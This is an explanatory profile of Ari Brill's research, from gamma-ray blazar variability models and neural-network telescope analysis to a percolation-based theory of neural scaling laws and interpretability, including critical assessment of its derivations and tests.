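# Ari Brill: from gamma-ray astrophysics to the theory of neural scaling

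## Who is Ari Brill, and how did they move from physics to AI safety?

Ari Brill, who also publishes as Aryeh Brill, is a former astrophysicist who now works in AI safety, a field that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They lead a team at Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation formerly called PIBBSS. The team builds artificial datasets whose hidden structure it knows in advance, and uses them to study what neural networks learn. In a biography on the forum LessWrong, Brill gives the aim as understanding how AI systems "develop internal representations of the world".

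Most of this work concerns neural scaling laws and mechanistic interpretability. A neural scaling law is the finding that a neural network's error falls as a power law as its size or training data grows. In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, for instance $y = c\,x^{-a}$. Here $y$ is the error, $x is the network's size or the amount of training data, and $a$ is the scaling exponent. The error falls faster when $a$ is larger. Taking logarithms gives $\log y = \log c - a \log x$, so a power law plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes.

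Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, puts measured exponents at around 0.1 across many kinds of network and task. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as much data multiplies the error by $10^{-0.1} \approx 0.79$, a drop of about a fifth. Halving the error takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much data, compared with four times as much if the exponent were 0.5. Anyone forecasting what larger models will achieve therefore needs to know what sets the exponent and how far it could rise.

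Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which internal features and computations a trained network uses to produce its outputs. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers try to split these into separate features, such as one that responds to French text. In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2025) calls the ability to identify and audit features a crucial step towards making AI systems safe, but says nobody has a good definition of a feature. If any function of the input counts, the term covers too much. If a feature has to match a concept that people understand, the network may not use such concepts. Some researchers call a property a feature if a large enough network would have a single neuron dedicated to it. Brill objects that this is circular because it assumes features are useful without explaining why. Brill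 instead starts from the structure of the data and uses it to explain both scaling laws and features.

### The career record

Brill completed a PhD at Columbia University in 2021 under the name Aryeh Louis Brill, advised by Reshmi Mukherjee. The thesis, *Advancing Blazar Science with Very-High-Energy Gamma-Ray Telescopes*, is about blazars, galaxies whose central black holes drive jets of matter almost straight at Earth. One chapter uses neural networks to separate gamma rays from background events in simulated telescope data. Neither the front matter of the thesis nor the LessWrong biography mentions Brill's earlier degrees.

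By August 2022 Brill was a NASA Postdoctoral Program Fellow at Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, the affiliation given on their sole-authored paper *Variability Signatures of a Burst Process in Flaring Gamma-ray Blazars* (2022). They still held the fellowship in February 2023, when they published *Self-Supervised Learning for Modeling Gamma-ray Variability in Blazars* (2023). For that paper they trained a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to fill in masked stretches of a blazar's brightness record. The papers do not give the fellowship's start and end dates.

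Brill's next dated paper, published in December 2024, was the one on neural scaling. It lists Brill's affiliation as "Independent" and gives a private email address. The acknowledgements credit a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a part of EA Funds that supports work on risks from advanced AI, among other things. They also credit NASA, through a contract with ORAU. ORAU had helped to run the NASA fellowship, so Brill most likely began the scaling research while still a fellow, though this isn't stated in the paper.

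In the reference list, Brill gives 6 February 2024 as the date they consulted several online essays about scaling and AI timelines, so they were gathering material for the theory within a year of the second blazar paper and well before the theory appeared. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, which builds on the scaling paper, is dated 31 October 2024 and was revised on 13 March 2025. In it, Brill again names no institution and credits only the Long-Term Future Fund. Neither paper gives the size or dates of the grant.

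Brill then joined Principles of Intelligence, at first as a research affiliate. That title appears in an older version of Brill's LessWrong biography, and the current version lists "Researcher". The exact start date is also unclear. Principles of Intelligence took on a group of affiliates over the year and a half before July 2026, so the earliest likely date is about the beginning of 2025. Brill was helping to publicise one of the organisation's events by July 2025, so spring or early summer of that year is a reasonable guess.

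In July 2026 the organisation announced PIRAMID (Physics-Informed Research for Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability), an internal research division with three teams. Brill leads the Data Models and Validation Methods team, Dmitry Vaintrob the learning theory team and Andrew Mack the interpretability tools team. Several of the division's leaders had previously been in the affiliate group. The UK AI Security Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) fund the division.

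Brill does not explain in any of these papers or biographies why they left astrophysics, but they do explain why they think the new work matters. In the scaling paper, Brill cites a 2024 review by Anwar and colleagues of open problems in making language models safe, which lists a unified theory of scaling among the key research questions. Brill adds that a better understanding of scaling may help people write policy for advanced AI.

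### Public writing and the physics hackathon

Besides writing the papers, Brill took part in AI safety discussions on LessWrong. Brill's posts there include "Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality", on how general large language models' abilities are, and a summary of the scaling paper. The complexity post appears to be older, judging by the order of the list.

Several comments draw on physics. One is about renormalisation, a set of techniques for tracking how the description of a physical system changes between fine and coarse scales. Another forum member had proposed that a network that generalises well moves from coarse scales to fine ones, adding structure as it goes. Brill asked whether the direction should be reversed. A network that classifies images compresses a detailed picture into a coarse label, and discarding irrelevant detail lets it cope with new pictures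 that differ only in that detail.

In another exchange, Brill used the scaling work to separate two meanings of "generalisation" and "memorisation". Suppose a dataset consists of clusters of different sizes, with common tasks in the large clusters and rare ones in the small. A network with unlimited data but little capacity does best by using that capacity on the common tasks, so generalising means handling the important parts of the data and memorising means handling the rare parts. A network with ample capacity but little data learns a rough version of everything, and memorising means getting the fine details and exceptions right. A researcher looking for the point where a network "starts to memorise" may therefore get different answers depending on whether they vary the network's size or the amount of data.

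Brill also mentored someone through SPAR, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced supervisors. The mentee wrote up the project as *Investigating Neural Scaling Laws Emerging from Deep Data Structure* and reported that it raised more questions than it answered.

The largest public event in this period was a hackathon for physicists on 25 to 27 July 2025. Apart Research ran it with PIBBSS and Timaeus, another AI safety research group, and offered $2,000 in prizes. The announcement, *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, is among the posts on Brill's profile, so Brill wrote or co-wrote it, but there is no breakdown of who wrote which part. Brill is not among the listed speakers or mentors. Two of the mentors, Eric Michaud and Alok Singh, had earlier commented on drafts of Brill's scaling paper.

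The organisers wanted to involve physicists because they thought AI safety, and interpretability especially, had plenty of experiments but too little theory. Physicists are used to building simplified models, finding patterns that recur across very different systems, and deciding which details matter at which scale. The organisers also warned that a physics term such as "universality" has a precise meaning that may not carry over to neural networks, and that people who build a simplified model need to find where it stops being useful. Participants could submit a written proposal or literature review instead of a conventional project, so people with little background in AI could take part.

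Two of the five problem areas are close to Brill's own research. One, on scaling laws, includes a suggestion to study the two explanations Brill had tried to unify in December 2024, one based on the dimension of the data and the other on discrete skills of unequal importance. The safety argument for the second area, mathematical models of data structure, is that a system learns its picture of the world from data and may become misaligned if it learns a wrong picture of goals, beliefs or causes. To detect such an error, researchers would need some account of the structure in the data.

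### Can people understand an AI's concepts?

Brill's most developed argument on the forum concerns natural abstractions. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail, and it is natural if the structure of the world makes it useful to many different agents. The usual example is the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, which summarise a vast number of molecules and which nearly anyone who wants to do something with the gas will use. If most useful concepts were like this, an AI would probably have the same concepts as people, and its goals would be much easier to read.

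The forum member Brill was answering held roughly that view. In their view, an intelligent agent often learns only late what it needs to achieve, like a board game player who finds out the winning conditions near the end. Until then, it makes sense to gather resources and information and to build general-purpose tools, which help with almost any outcome. Agents with very different final goals will therefore want to understand the same world, and a generally intelligent one can pick up any natural abstraction when it needs to. People are generally intelligent in this sense, so even if an AI came to care about something as strange as "molecular squiggles", a person who paid attention could understand what it cared about.

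Brill accepted much of this for intermediate goals. Final goals are harder because they can be almost anything, and an agent with an unusual one will need extra concepts to describe it. Brill thought an AI would probably be able to understand people. Evolution shaped basic human values around survival and reproduction, so natural abstractions may be enough to describe them. This is less certain for cultural values, because Brill doubted that anyone except a religious Jew would naturally develop the concept of a kosher animal. But an AI that needed to predict human behaviour would have good reason to learn such concepts anyway. Brill was less hopeful that people would understand an AI.

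Brill's main objection is that the opposing argument conflates two abilities: forming one's own concepts by mentally summarizing regularities in what one observes, and working out what another agent's concept implies about the world. Having the first ability does not guarantee the second. A new concept often builds on many layers of simpler ones, and someone who lacks those has to learn them all before the new concept makes sense. An agent with limited time and memory may never manage this, even if every concept involved is natural.

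People forming their own concepts also have a goal that tells them which regularities to look for. When they study another agent, they don't know its goal, and the range of possibilities is enormous. Brill argues that the gas example hides this difficulty, because a gas has one obvious summary with no useful levels in between. Most real situations offer a huge number of equally valid abstractions at many levels of detail, and each agent learns only the few that serve its purposes. Two agents capable of learning the same concept could still learn different ones because they pursued different goals.

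This matters for a proposal to make AI systems safe by retargeting them. If a trained network contains a general process that searches for ways to reach a goal, engineers might find the part that specifies the goal and replace it with a better one. Brill worries about a system that training has left with an arbitrary goal that has no short description in human terms. Engineers who cannot recognise the old goal may not know what to overwrite, or whether the change will break something else. They might still find the goal by its role, for example by changing one component and watching what the system then pursues, but that would not answer Brill's question about side effects.

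Neither side of the exchange offers an experiment. Their positions are closer than they look, because a concept can be learnable in principle but take too long to learn in practice. How often that happens with real AI systems is an empirical question, and some of the evidence favours Brill's opponent. In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill cites work by Huh and colleagues (2024) suggesting that networks trained on different data for different purposes may come to represent the world similarly because they all learn from the same reality. Brill still gives goals a role, since the designers' choice of input format affects what structure a network can find, and the network's task determines which parts are worth representing.

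## What did Brill study as an astrophysicist?

As an astrophysicist, Brill mainly studied why blazars change in brightness. Matter falling onto the central black hole powers a blazar's jet, which looks especially bright because its particles move towards Earth at close to the speed of light. The brightness varies over periods ranging from minutes to years. During a flare, which may last days or weeks, the gamma-ray output can rise as much as a hundredfold. Astronomers do not know what causes flares, or whether they are a separate process from a blazar's ordinary emission. But a flare that rises in minutes must come from a small region, because a source cannot brighten as a whole in less time than light takes to cross it.

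Much of Brill's data came from the Large Area Telescope on NASA's Fermi satellite, launched in June 2008. A gamma ray entering the detector hits a layer of tungsten and turns into an electron and a positron. Silicon sensors track the pair to determine where the gamma ray came from, and crystals measure the gamma ray's energy. The telescope scans the whole sky about every three hours, so it has produced long brightness records, called light curves, for thousands of blazars. Astronomers average the brightness over time bins of a day, a week or longer. Short bins show quick changes but contain fewer gamma rays.

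The highest-energy gamma rays are too rare to study with a detector small enough to launch into space, so astronomers look for them from the ground. When such a gamma ray hits the atmosphere, it sets off a shower of particles that emits a brief flash of Cherenkov light. VERITAS, an array of four 12-metre telescopes in southern Arizona, photographs these flashes.

### The thesis and the telescope software

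In the thesis, Brill set out to explain blazar emission and to build better tools for observing it. One chapter is about counting blazars by their true luminosity. Ground-based telescopes see only a small patch of sky, and astronomers often point them at a blazar because it is flaring, so the archives make blazars look brighter than they usually are. Brill worked out how to correct for this using Fermi's steadier record, and used simulated data to estimate how well a VERITAS survey could do. Another chapter describes software for running the camera of a prototype telescope for the Cherenkov Telescope Array, a much larger observatory then in development.

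The machine-learning chapter deals with distinguishing gamma rays from the background of cosmic rays, which also cause showers in the atmosphere and far outnumber gamma rays. The usual analysis classifies events using a few numbers that describe each image's shape, while a neural network can use the whole image. Brill and collaborators including Daniel Nieto, Bryan Kim and Tjark Miener built CTLearn, an open-source package for training such networks. According to the thesis, Brill designed its general framework, wrote a significant part of the code and built the models that combine images from several telescopes.

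In one of those models, a convolutional network, a type suited to images, turns each telescope's picture into a list of numbers. A recurrent network then processes the lists in sequence, updating a running summary with each one. The team scored each model by the probability that it would rank a random gamma ray above a random proton, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. On simulated events, the combined model scored around 0.90 for most of the proposed telescope designs, and up to 0.98 when at least four telescopes had recorded the shower.

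A recurrent network reads its inputs in order, so the order of the images might matter. An earlier group had sorted them by brightness, which roughly indicates how close each telescope was to the centre of the shower. In *Investigating a Deep Learning Method to Analyze Images from Multiple Gamma-ray Telescopes* (2020), Brill, Feng and colleagues tested this sorting on 250,000 simulated events. It didn't improve accuracy, which was 80.2%, compared with 80.6% for an arbitrary fixed order. They suggested that brightness may carry too little information about the telescopes' positions.

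Other researchers have since used CTLearn on real observations. *The performance of the MAGIC telescopes using deep convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes using it to detect sources such as the Crab Nebula in data from MAGIC, a pair of telescopes in the Canary Islands. The paper compares the results with those of the observatory's standard analysis.

### Three flaring quasars

The thesis also contains an early version of a joint VERITAS and Fermi study of three blazars: 3C 279, PKS 1222+216 and Ton 599. All three are flat spectrum radio quasars, which are typically brighter and more variable in gamma rays than BL Lac objects, the other main type of blazar. The published paper, *Variability and Spectral Characteristics of Three Flaring Gamma-ray Quasars* (Adams, Batshoun and colleagues, 2021), used ten years of Fermi data and almost 100 hours of VERITAS observations. Brill led the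 paper and wrote most of the text.

Brill first looked at how often each quasar reached each level of brightness. Astronomers commonly describe blazars with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the brightness follows a bell curve, as expected if many random factors multiply together. Tavecchio and colleagues had proposed an alternative in 2020, based on magnetic disturbances in the disk of matter around the black hole. In their model, the brightness tends to return to a typical level but also varies randomly, and the random changes are larger when the source is brighter. This makes very bright episodes more common than in a lognormal distribution. The model fitted all three quasars better than the lognormal did. For 3C 279, the reduced chi-squared, a measure of misfit that should be near 1, was 2.95 for the new model and 14.7 for the lognormal, so the new model was much better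 but still not a close match.

The team then selected ten flaring periods of 3C 279, lasting between one and eleven days. They fitted each with one or more peaks that rise and decay exponentially, using their own judgement about where to start and adding peaks until the fit was good enough. This gave 24 peaks, the fastest of which had a rise time of 36 ± 13 minutes. The peaks showed no significant tendency to rise faster than they decayed (p = 0.178).

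The components' durations varied by a factor of about 100, but their fluence, the total energy received per unit area, varied by a factor of only about 10. Simulations of magnetic reconnection give a similar pattern. In reconnection, magnetic field lines break and rejoin, releasing energy into blobs of plasma called plasmoids. Large, slow plasmoids make longer flares than small, fast ones, but both give off similar amounts of energy towards the observer.

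VERITAS detected flares from PKS 1222+216 and Ton 599 but none from 3C 279, although 3C 279 is the brightest of the three in the Fermi data. Brill also estimated that the two detected flares could have produced high-energy neutrinos, but that the IceCube detector in Antarctica would detect at most about 0.001 of these neutrinos per flare on average, so we can learn very little from its detecting none.

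### Flares as chance bunches of bursts

In the 2022 paper on burst processes, Brill pointed out that the distribution Tavecchio and colleagues had derived is a standard one, the inverse gamma distribution, and found a different way to arrive at it. Suppose a blazar's gamma rays come in short bursts that arrive at random at an average rate $r$, and each burst has the same fluence $E$. If the bursts are too brief to see individually within time bins of length $T$, all that matters is how many arrive and how closely they follow one another. The mean number per bin is

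$$\alpha = rT.$$

Brill treats each burst as if its energy were spread evenly over the waiting time $t$ between bursts, so it contributes a flux (energy per unit area per unit time) of $E/t$. Waiting times between independent random events follow an exponential distribution. One over the flux is proportional to the waiting time, so it follows an exponential distribution too. Averaging it over the $\alpha$ bursts in a bin gives a gamma distribution, and turning it back into flux gives the inverse gamma distribution:

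$$f(F) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,\frac{e^{-\beta/F}}{F^{\alpha+1}}.$$

Here $F$ is the flux, $\beta$ sets the overall brightness and $\Gamma(\alpha)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At high flux the exponential term is close to 1, which leaves a power law, $F^{-(\alpha+1)}$. With fewer bursts per bin, the power law falls more slowly and extreme brightness occurs more often.

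Blazars are also more active in some months than in others, so Brill added a correlation between each bin and the next. The full model's three free parameters are the average burst rate, the fluence of a burst, and the timescale over which the correlation fades.

The burst rate has the largest effect on the light curve's appearance. At very low rates, most bins are empty and the blazar produces an occasional "loner flare". At moderate rates, a few bursts arriving close together can make a bin much brighter than average, and the correlation stretches the brightening over several bins, producing flares without a separate mechanism. At high rates, every bin contains nearly the same number of bursts, and the flux distribution becomes almost lognormal, with a variance in the logarithm of the flux of about $1/\alpha$. Brill later took a similar approach to machine learning, modelling training data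 as the product of a random process.

Astronomers had often interpreted lognormal brightness as a sign that random factors were multiplying together. They had interpreted another common pattern the same way, in which a blazar's fluctuations grow roughly in proportion to its average brightness. Brill's simulated light curves show both patterns even though the bursts in them add together, so neither pattern is enough to establish a multiplicative process.

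The model also predicts how variability depends on the choice of time bin. For $\alpha > 2$, the relative spread, meaning the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha - 2}}.$$

A blazar that averages two bursts a day has an average of 14 bursts in a weekly bin, which gives a relative spread of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29. A four-week bin contains 56 on average, which gives $1/\sqrt{54}$, or about 0.14. Making the bins four times longer therefore roughly halves the spread. This example ignores the correlation between bins. If neighbouring weeks tend to be bright or faint together, averaging four of them should smooth out less of the variation.

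Brill simulated four light curves, each covering 12 years in weekly bins, and compared them informally with known types of blazar, but did not test this prediction on real light curves. For the one meant to resemble 3C 279, Brill took the burst rate from the quasar study: 24 components in 54 days of flaring, or about 0.44 a day. The simulated curve has bright flares separated by quieter stretches, much like the real source. Cutting the rate by a factor of 50 and raising the fluence by the same factor produced loner flares, and higher rates produced curves like those of BL Lac objects.

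Brill compares the simulation's effective $\alpha$ of about 2.3 with a value of 2.0 fitted to the real data from 3C 279, but the simulation uses weekly bins and the fit used daily ones. At the same burst rate, Brill's formulas would give only about 1.1 for daily bins, so the agreement is weaker than the comparison suggests. The burst rate may also be too high for the ten years as a whole, because it comes from flaring periods alone.

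Brill acknowledges several other limits. The model requires bursts too short to resolve, but some components of 3C 279's flares lasted around 100 hours, longer than the daily bins. Real bursts probably also differ in fluence. When Brill let the fluence vary by up to a factor of ten, there were more faint bins than the formula predicts, but the bright tail remained. If some physical process forces a minimum gap between bursts, it would cut off the bright tail, which distinguishes the model from a lognormal one. Very bright bins are also rare, so measuring the tail well takes a long record.

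Even a perfect fit to the distribution could not distinguish the burst model from that of Tavecchio and colleagues, because both give the same curve. Brill suggests plasmoids as the source of the bursts because they have similar fluences in simulations, but the statistical model would work as well with any other source of short, similar bursts.

### A Transformer for light curves

The burst model assumes a particular shape for the flux distribution. At the end of the thesis, Brill had proposed using deep learning to find patterns in blazar variability. In the 2023 paper, Brill tried training a network to learn the distribution from the data instead. The network was a small, four-layer version of BERT, a Transformer that learns language by filling in missing words.

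The data were weekly Fermi light curves from August 2008 to March 2022. After removing unreliable measurements and sources with too few reliable ones, Brill had 689 blazars. Each input to the network covered 101 weeks. Brill selected 20% of the points at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the hidden values from the rest.

Because blazar brightness is partly random, the network predicted 19 quantiles, from the 5% to the 95% level, rather than a single best guess, which would lose much of the information. The 95% quantile, for example, is the brightness that the true value should stay below 95% of the time. Brill trained the network with a loss that penalises errors unevenly. For the 95% quantile, a guess that is too low is penalised 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

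Brill used the trained network to test whether light curves look different when played backwards, as they would if, for instance, a flare made the following weeks more erratic. Brill hid one point at a time, had the network predict it with time running forwards and then backwards, and compared the widths of the two predicted distributions. The average relative difference was 0.002 ± 0.004, which is consistent with zero. A network trained on simulated light curves with no built-in direction gave −0.002 ± 0.003. Brill used the size of that offset to estimate the method's error, and put an upper limit of about 0.01 on the asymmetry at 95% confidence.

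This gives some support to models that work the same way in both directions of time, including Brill's burst model. But the test covers only the average size of week-to-week variation, so individual flares could still rise and fall at different speeds. Brill also did not run the method on simulated curves with a known asymmetry, which would have shown how reliably the network could detect one. The predicted spread includes measurement error as well as real changes in the blazar. Brill suggested training the network to predict the measurement error too, so that later studies could separate the two.

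## What is Brill's explanation of neural scaling laws, and how well has it been tested?

Brill's theory of neural scaling brings together two earlier explanations. According to one of them, a network fits a smooth function to data with a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that the data really vary in only a few independent directions. Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, start with a simple model that divides a $D$-dimensional cube of data into $N$ smaller cubes and predicts one constant value in each. If the small cubes have sides of length $\ell$, then $N = \ell^{-D}$. A function with a limited rate of change varies within a small cube by at most an amount proportional to $\ell$. The mean squared error, or loss, $L$ is then at most proportional to $\ell^2$, which gives

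$$L \propto N^{-2/D}.$$

Networks built from ReLU units, a common type whose output consists of straight-line pieces, can fit a slope in each region instead of a constant, which raises the exponent to about $4/D$. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks, and tested it on image classifiers and language models. The exponent of 0.076 measured for language models would imply a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan could only put a lower bound on the dimension of language data because estimates become very uncertain when the dimension is high.

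The other explanation is about discrete skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, starting with the most useful. Suppose the $k$-th quantum is needed for a share of examples proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta still makes errors on the rest, so its loss above the minimum is proportional to

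$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

If every quantum takes up the same amount of capacity, the scaling exponent for model size is $\alpha$. For data, they assume that the network needs some minimum number of examples of each quantum to learn it. With $M$ training examples, it can learn roughly $M^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta, so the exponent is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

They tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks with $\alpha = 0.4$. Networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, but the average over all subtasks followed a smooth power law. In real language models, predictions improved abruptly at one model size for a few words, but at several sizes for most words, which would mean that those predictions depend on several quanta. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one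 for training steps.

Neither explanation accounts for why so many kinds of data should be low-dimensional or follow a power law of usefulness. Brill tried to derive both properties from more basic assumptions.

### From data to clusters

Brill first assumes that the right way to handle an input depends on its context. A language model may have to write a sonnet, a Python program or a chess move. Brill therefore splits the task into two steps, choosing a function $f_x$ that suits the input $x$ and then applying it to get the answer, $y = f_x(x)$.

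Next, Brill represents all possible inputs as points on a lattice. The lattice has $d$ dimensions, one for each way the input can vary once symmetries are removed. (A dog is still a dog wherever it is in the picture, for example.) Two neighbouring points $x_i$ and $x_j$ get a bond if their functions are interchangeable:

$$f_i(x_i) = f_j(x_i) \quad\text{and}\quad f_i(x_j) = f_j(x_j).$$

Points linked by a chain of bonds form a cluster, and a network can generalise within that cluster. If a point has no bonds, the network can only memorise it.

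The second assumption, which Brill calls general-purpose learning, is that the learning system has no built-in knowledge of the task. People can express the same meaning in speech, writing or sign, so the input format is essentially arbitrary. Brill infers that the pattern of bonds will look random relative to the input format, and gives every possible bond the same probability $p$ of being present.

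This makes the data an example of percolation, the formation of clusters when sites or bonds on a lattice are occupied at random. Physicists have used percolation theory to study systems such as porous rock and networks. When $p$ is low, all clusters are finite. A cluster that spans the whole system first appears at a critical value $p_c$, called the percolation threshold. Well above the threshold, this cluster contains most of the occupied sites.

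### Cluster sizes at the threshold

In six or more dimensions, a path through a cluster almost never meets itself, so physicists can replace the lattice with an endlessly branching tree called a Bethe lattice. Each site has $2d$ neighbours, so a path arriving at a site has $2d-1$ ways to continue, each open with probability $p$. A cluster can keep growing only if $(2d-1)p$ is at least 1, so the threshold is $p_c = 1/(2d-1)$, or about 0.005 for $d = 100$.

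Near the threshold, the number of clusters of size $s$ per site is approximately

$$n_s \propto s^{-\tau} e^{-as}, \qquad a \propto (p_c-p)^2.$$

In a later paper, Brill gives the textbook argument for the value of $\tau$. Counting the sites reachable from a given site shows that the mean cluster size grows as $(p_c-p)^{-1}$. Calculating the same mean from $n_s$ gives $(p_c-p)^{-2(3-\tau)}$. The two exponents agree only if $\tau = 5/2$. At the threshold, $a$ is zero, so $n_s$ follows a pure power law, $s^{-5/2}$.

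The intrinsic dimension comes from the shape of the clusters. In a cluster of $s$ sites, the number of steps between two typical sites grows as $\sqrt{s}$. In a high-dimensional space those steps form a random walk, which covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps. The cluster's width therefore grows as $s^{1/4}$, so its dimension is 4, however many input variables there are.

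To connect this to quanta, Brill ranks the clusters by size. The probability that a random site belongs to a cluster of size $s$ or larger is

$$P(s) \propto \int_s^\infty u \cdot u^{-5/2}\,du \propto s^{-1/2}.$$

Brill takes the rank $k$ to be proportional to $P(s)$, so the $k$-th largest cluster has a size proportional to $k^{-2}$.

However, this step does not hold for a complete lattice. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, whereas $P(s)$ is the share of sites they contain. The number of clusters of size $s$ or larger falls as $s^{-3/2}$, so the $k$-th largest has size proportional to $k^{-2/3}$. Brill's $k^{-2}$ is correct for clusters sampled by picking sites at random and taking the cluster around each one, which favours large clusters. On the complete lattice, most occupied sites belong to small clusters, and the exponents Brill derives from $k^{-2}$ would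 not follow.

### From clusters to exponents

Learning a cluster's function reduces the loss in proportion to the number of inputs in the cluster. Brill argues that this is also approximately true when a network predicts a missing word. The clusters therefore act as quanta with $\alpha + 1 = 2$, so $\alpha = 1$. Michaud and colleagues had left $\alpha$ as a free parameter.

Each cluster also has a function that the network needs to approximate. If the network devotes $n_k$ units of capacity to the $k$-th cluster, that cluster contributes

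$$L_k \propto k^{-2}\, n_k^{-c/D}.$$

Here $c$ is 2 for a model that predicts constant values and 4 for a ReLU network. An ideal network would always use its next unit of capacity where it reduces the loss most, which leads to

$$n_k \propto k^{-2/(1+c/D)}.$$

For a ReLU network and $D = 4$, the $k$th-largest cluster gets $1/k$ as much capacity as the largest, so the tenth-largest gets a tenth as much. Clusters beyond a certain rank get none. Brill therefore expects networks to learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, which may hide sudden jumps in ability.

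With limited data, the $k$-th cluster supplies a number of examples proportional to $M k^{-2}$. Clusters ranked beyond about $\sqrt{M}$ probably do not appear in the training set at all, and together they contribute a loss proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$. The scaling exponents depend on whether missing clusters or poor approximation causes more of the error:

| Case | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
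|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold, functions easy to approximate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Near the threshold, functions hard to approximate | $c/D$ | $c/D$ |
| Above the threshold, one dominant cluster | $c/D$ | $c/D$ |

For a ReLU network at the threshold, $c/D = 1$, which is high enough for the data exponent to be 0.5. For model size, this value is at the boundary between the two cases, so the loss falls almost as fast as $1/N$, with a logarithmic correction. Below the threshold, Brill expects similar behaviour but leaves the detailed analysis for later. Far above it, the dominant cluster's dimension rises towards $d$, and learning becomes very inefficient. With 100 input dimensions, the exponent for a ReLU network would drop to 0.04.

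Brill's forum comment on the two meanings of generalisation draws on these two kinds of scaling. Brill added that studying data scaling avoids measuring a network's effective capacity, though in practice developers increase model size and data together. In the comment, Brill describes a network with limited data as learning a rough version of everything, but in the theory such a network misses the smallest clusters completely.

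### Tests on simulated data

Brill tested the predictions on simulated clusters with $d = 100$. Each dataset had 316 clusters of between 300 and 30 million sites. Each site's value was its parent's value plus random noise, so nearby sites had similar values. The task was to predict the values of sites left out of training. Brill used a form of nearest-neighbour regression, which takes the value of the closest training point, measured in steps along the cluster, as its prediction. When that point was far away, the method moved the prediction towards the average.

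Within individual clusters, the loss fell at the expected rate, but some clusters needed more training points than others before it began to fall. Brill corrected for this by fitting a scale factor for each cluster. The factors ranged from 1 to about 20, typically around 5. There were no other parameters to adjust. Brill then tried 2,000 random ways of dividing 500 units of capacity among the clusters, and the best were close to the predicted division. The scaling curves, computed with 50 random seeds, also matched the theory well.

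This is good evidence that the approximations in the later part of the derivation work, but the test was easy. Brill used nearest-neighbour regression instead of training a neural network, and gave it each point's cluster, which a real network would have to work out. Nearest-neighbour regression has $c = 2$, so $c/D$ is 0.5 and the predicted slope approaches 0.5 for both model size and data. The exponent of 1 for model size was therefore not tested. Brill also grew each cluster outward from a starting site. Choosing clusters this way does produce the $k^{-2}$ law, so the simulation could not reveal the problem with applying that law to a complete lattice.

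In a forum summary of the paper, Brill described plans to use more realistic toy models next. A follow-up project that Brill mentored through SPAR moved toward such models. Its author, identified only as Nathaniel in the write-up *Investigating Neural Scaling Laws Emerging from Deep Data Structure*, placed a single critical cluster in an ordinary vector space, with each site a random step away from its parent. Large clusters take up too much memory, so Nathaniel built smaller ones and joined them at random points. The method relies on a cluster being statistically similar at every scale.

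Nearest-neighbour regression on this data gave a slope of −0.49 on logarithmic axes, close to the predicted −0.5, and as expected the slope did not depend on the number of dimensions of the space. For neural networks the predicted slope was −1, but two attempts gave about −0.7 and −0.5, even after extensive tuning.

Nathaniel first checked whether the data had dimension 4. Some estimation methods indicated that it did, but the estimates were very noisy. Another possibility was that the function the networks had to learn, which came from another, randomly generated network, might have been too simple. More complicated functions sometimes gave the expected slope, but only over short ranges: from about 100 to 200 in one version and from 1,000 to 10,000 in another. Under Sharma and Kaplan's theory, an unusually simple function should make the loss fall faster, so simplicity alone doesn't explain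 the shallow slopes. Imperfect training may be a better explanation. Because there was only one cluster, the project tested function approximation but not Brill's prediction about how a network divides its capacity among many clusters.

### Comparison with language models

Brill compared the theory with Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 whose developers fitted the loss with the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{P^{a_m}} + \frac{B}{M^{a_d}}.$$

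Here $P$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), $M$ is the amount of training data and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The developers reported exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. In a 2024 reanalysis, Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.35 ± 0.02 and 0.37 ± 0.02, respectively. These figures are now historical and may not describe current models.

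Brill predicts an exponent of 0.5 for data. Training on 100 times as much data would then cut the reducible loss, the part that more data can remove, by a factor of 10. With an exponent of 0.37, the factor is about 5.5. Brill treats the prediction as a limit on what a network can achieve and concludes that language models could become somewhat more efficient. But the gap could also mean that the theory does not describe language. A result below 0.5 cannot refute the limit, and even a result above it might not, because Brill assumes that training examples are a random sample and suggests that developers might beat the limit by choosing them more cleverly.

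The comparison is also difficult because Brill does not model the training process or make predictions for networks that see each example only once, which is how developers usually train large language models.

For model size, the theory measures capacity in effective degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways a network can adjust its output, and nobody knows how to convert parameters into these. If the two are proportional, the predicted exponent is 1, far above the observed 0.35. Brill thinks a network that learns useful representations probably has fewer degrees of freedom than parameters, because its features are not independent. One possibility is that capacity is proportional to the network's width, the length of the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. In the Chinchilla family, width grows as $P^{0.387}$, so the predicted exponent would be 0.387, close to the observed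 value. This match is weak support for the theory, because it also depends on how Chinchilla's developers chose to balance width and depth. Depending on which conversion is right, language models may already be close to the limit or far from it.

### Are the assumptions realistic?

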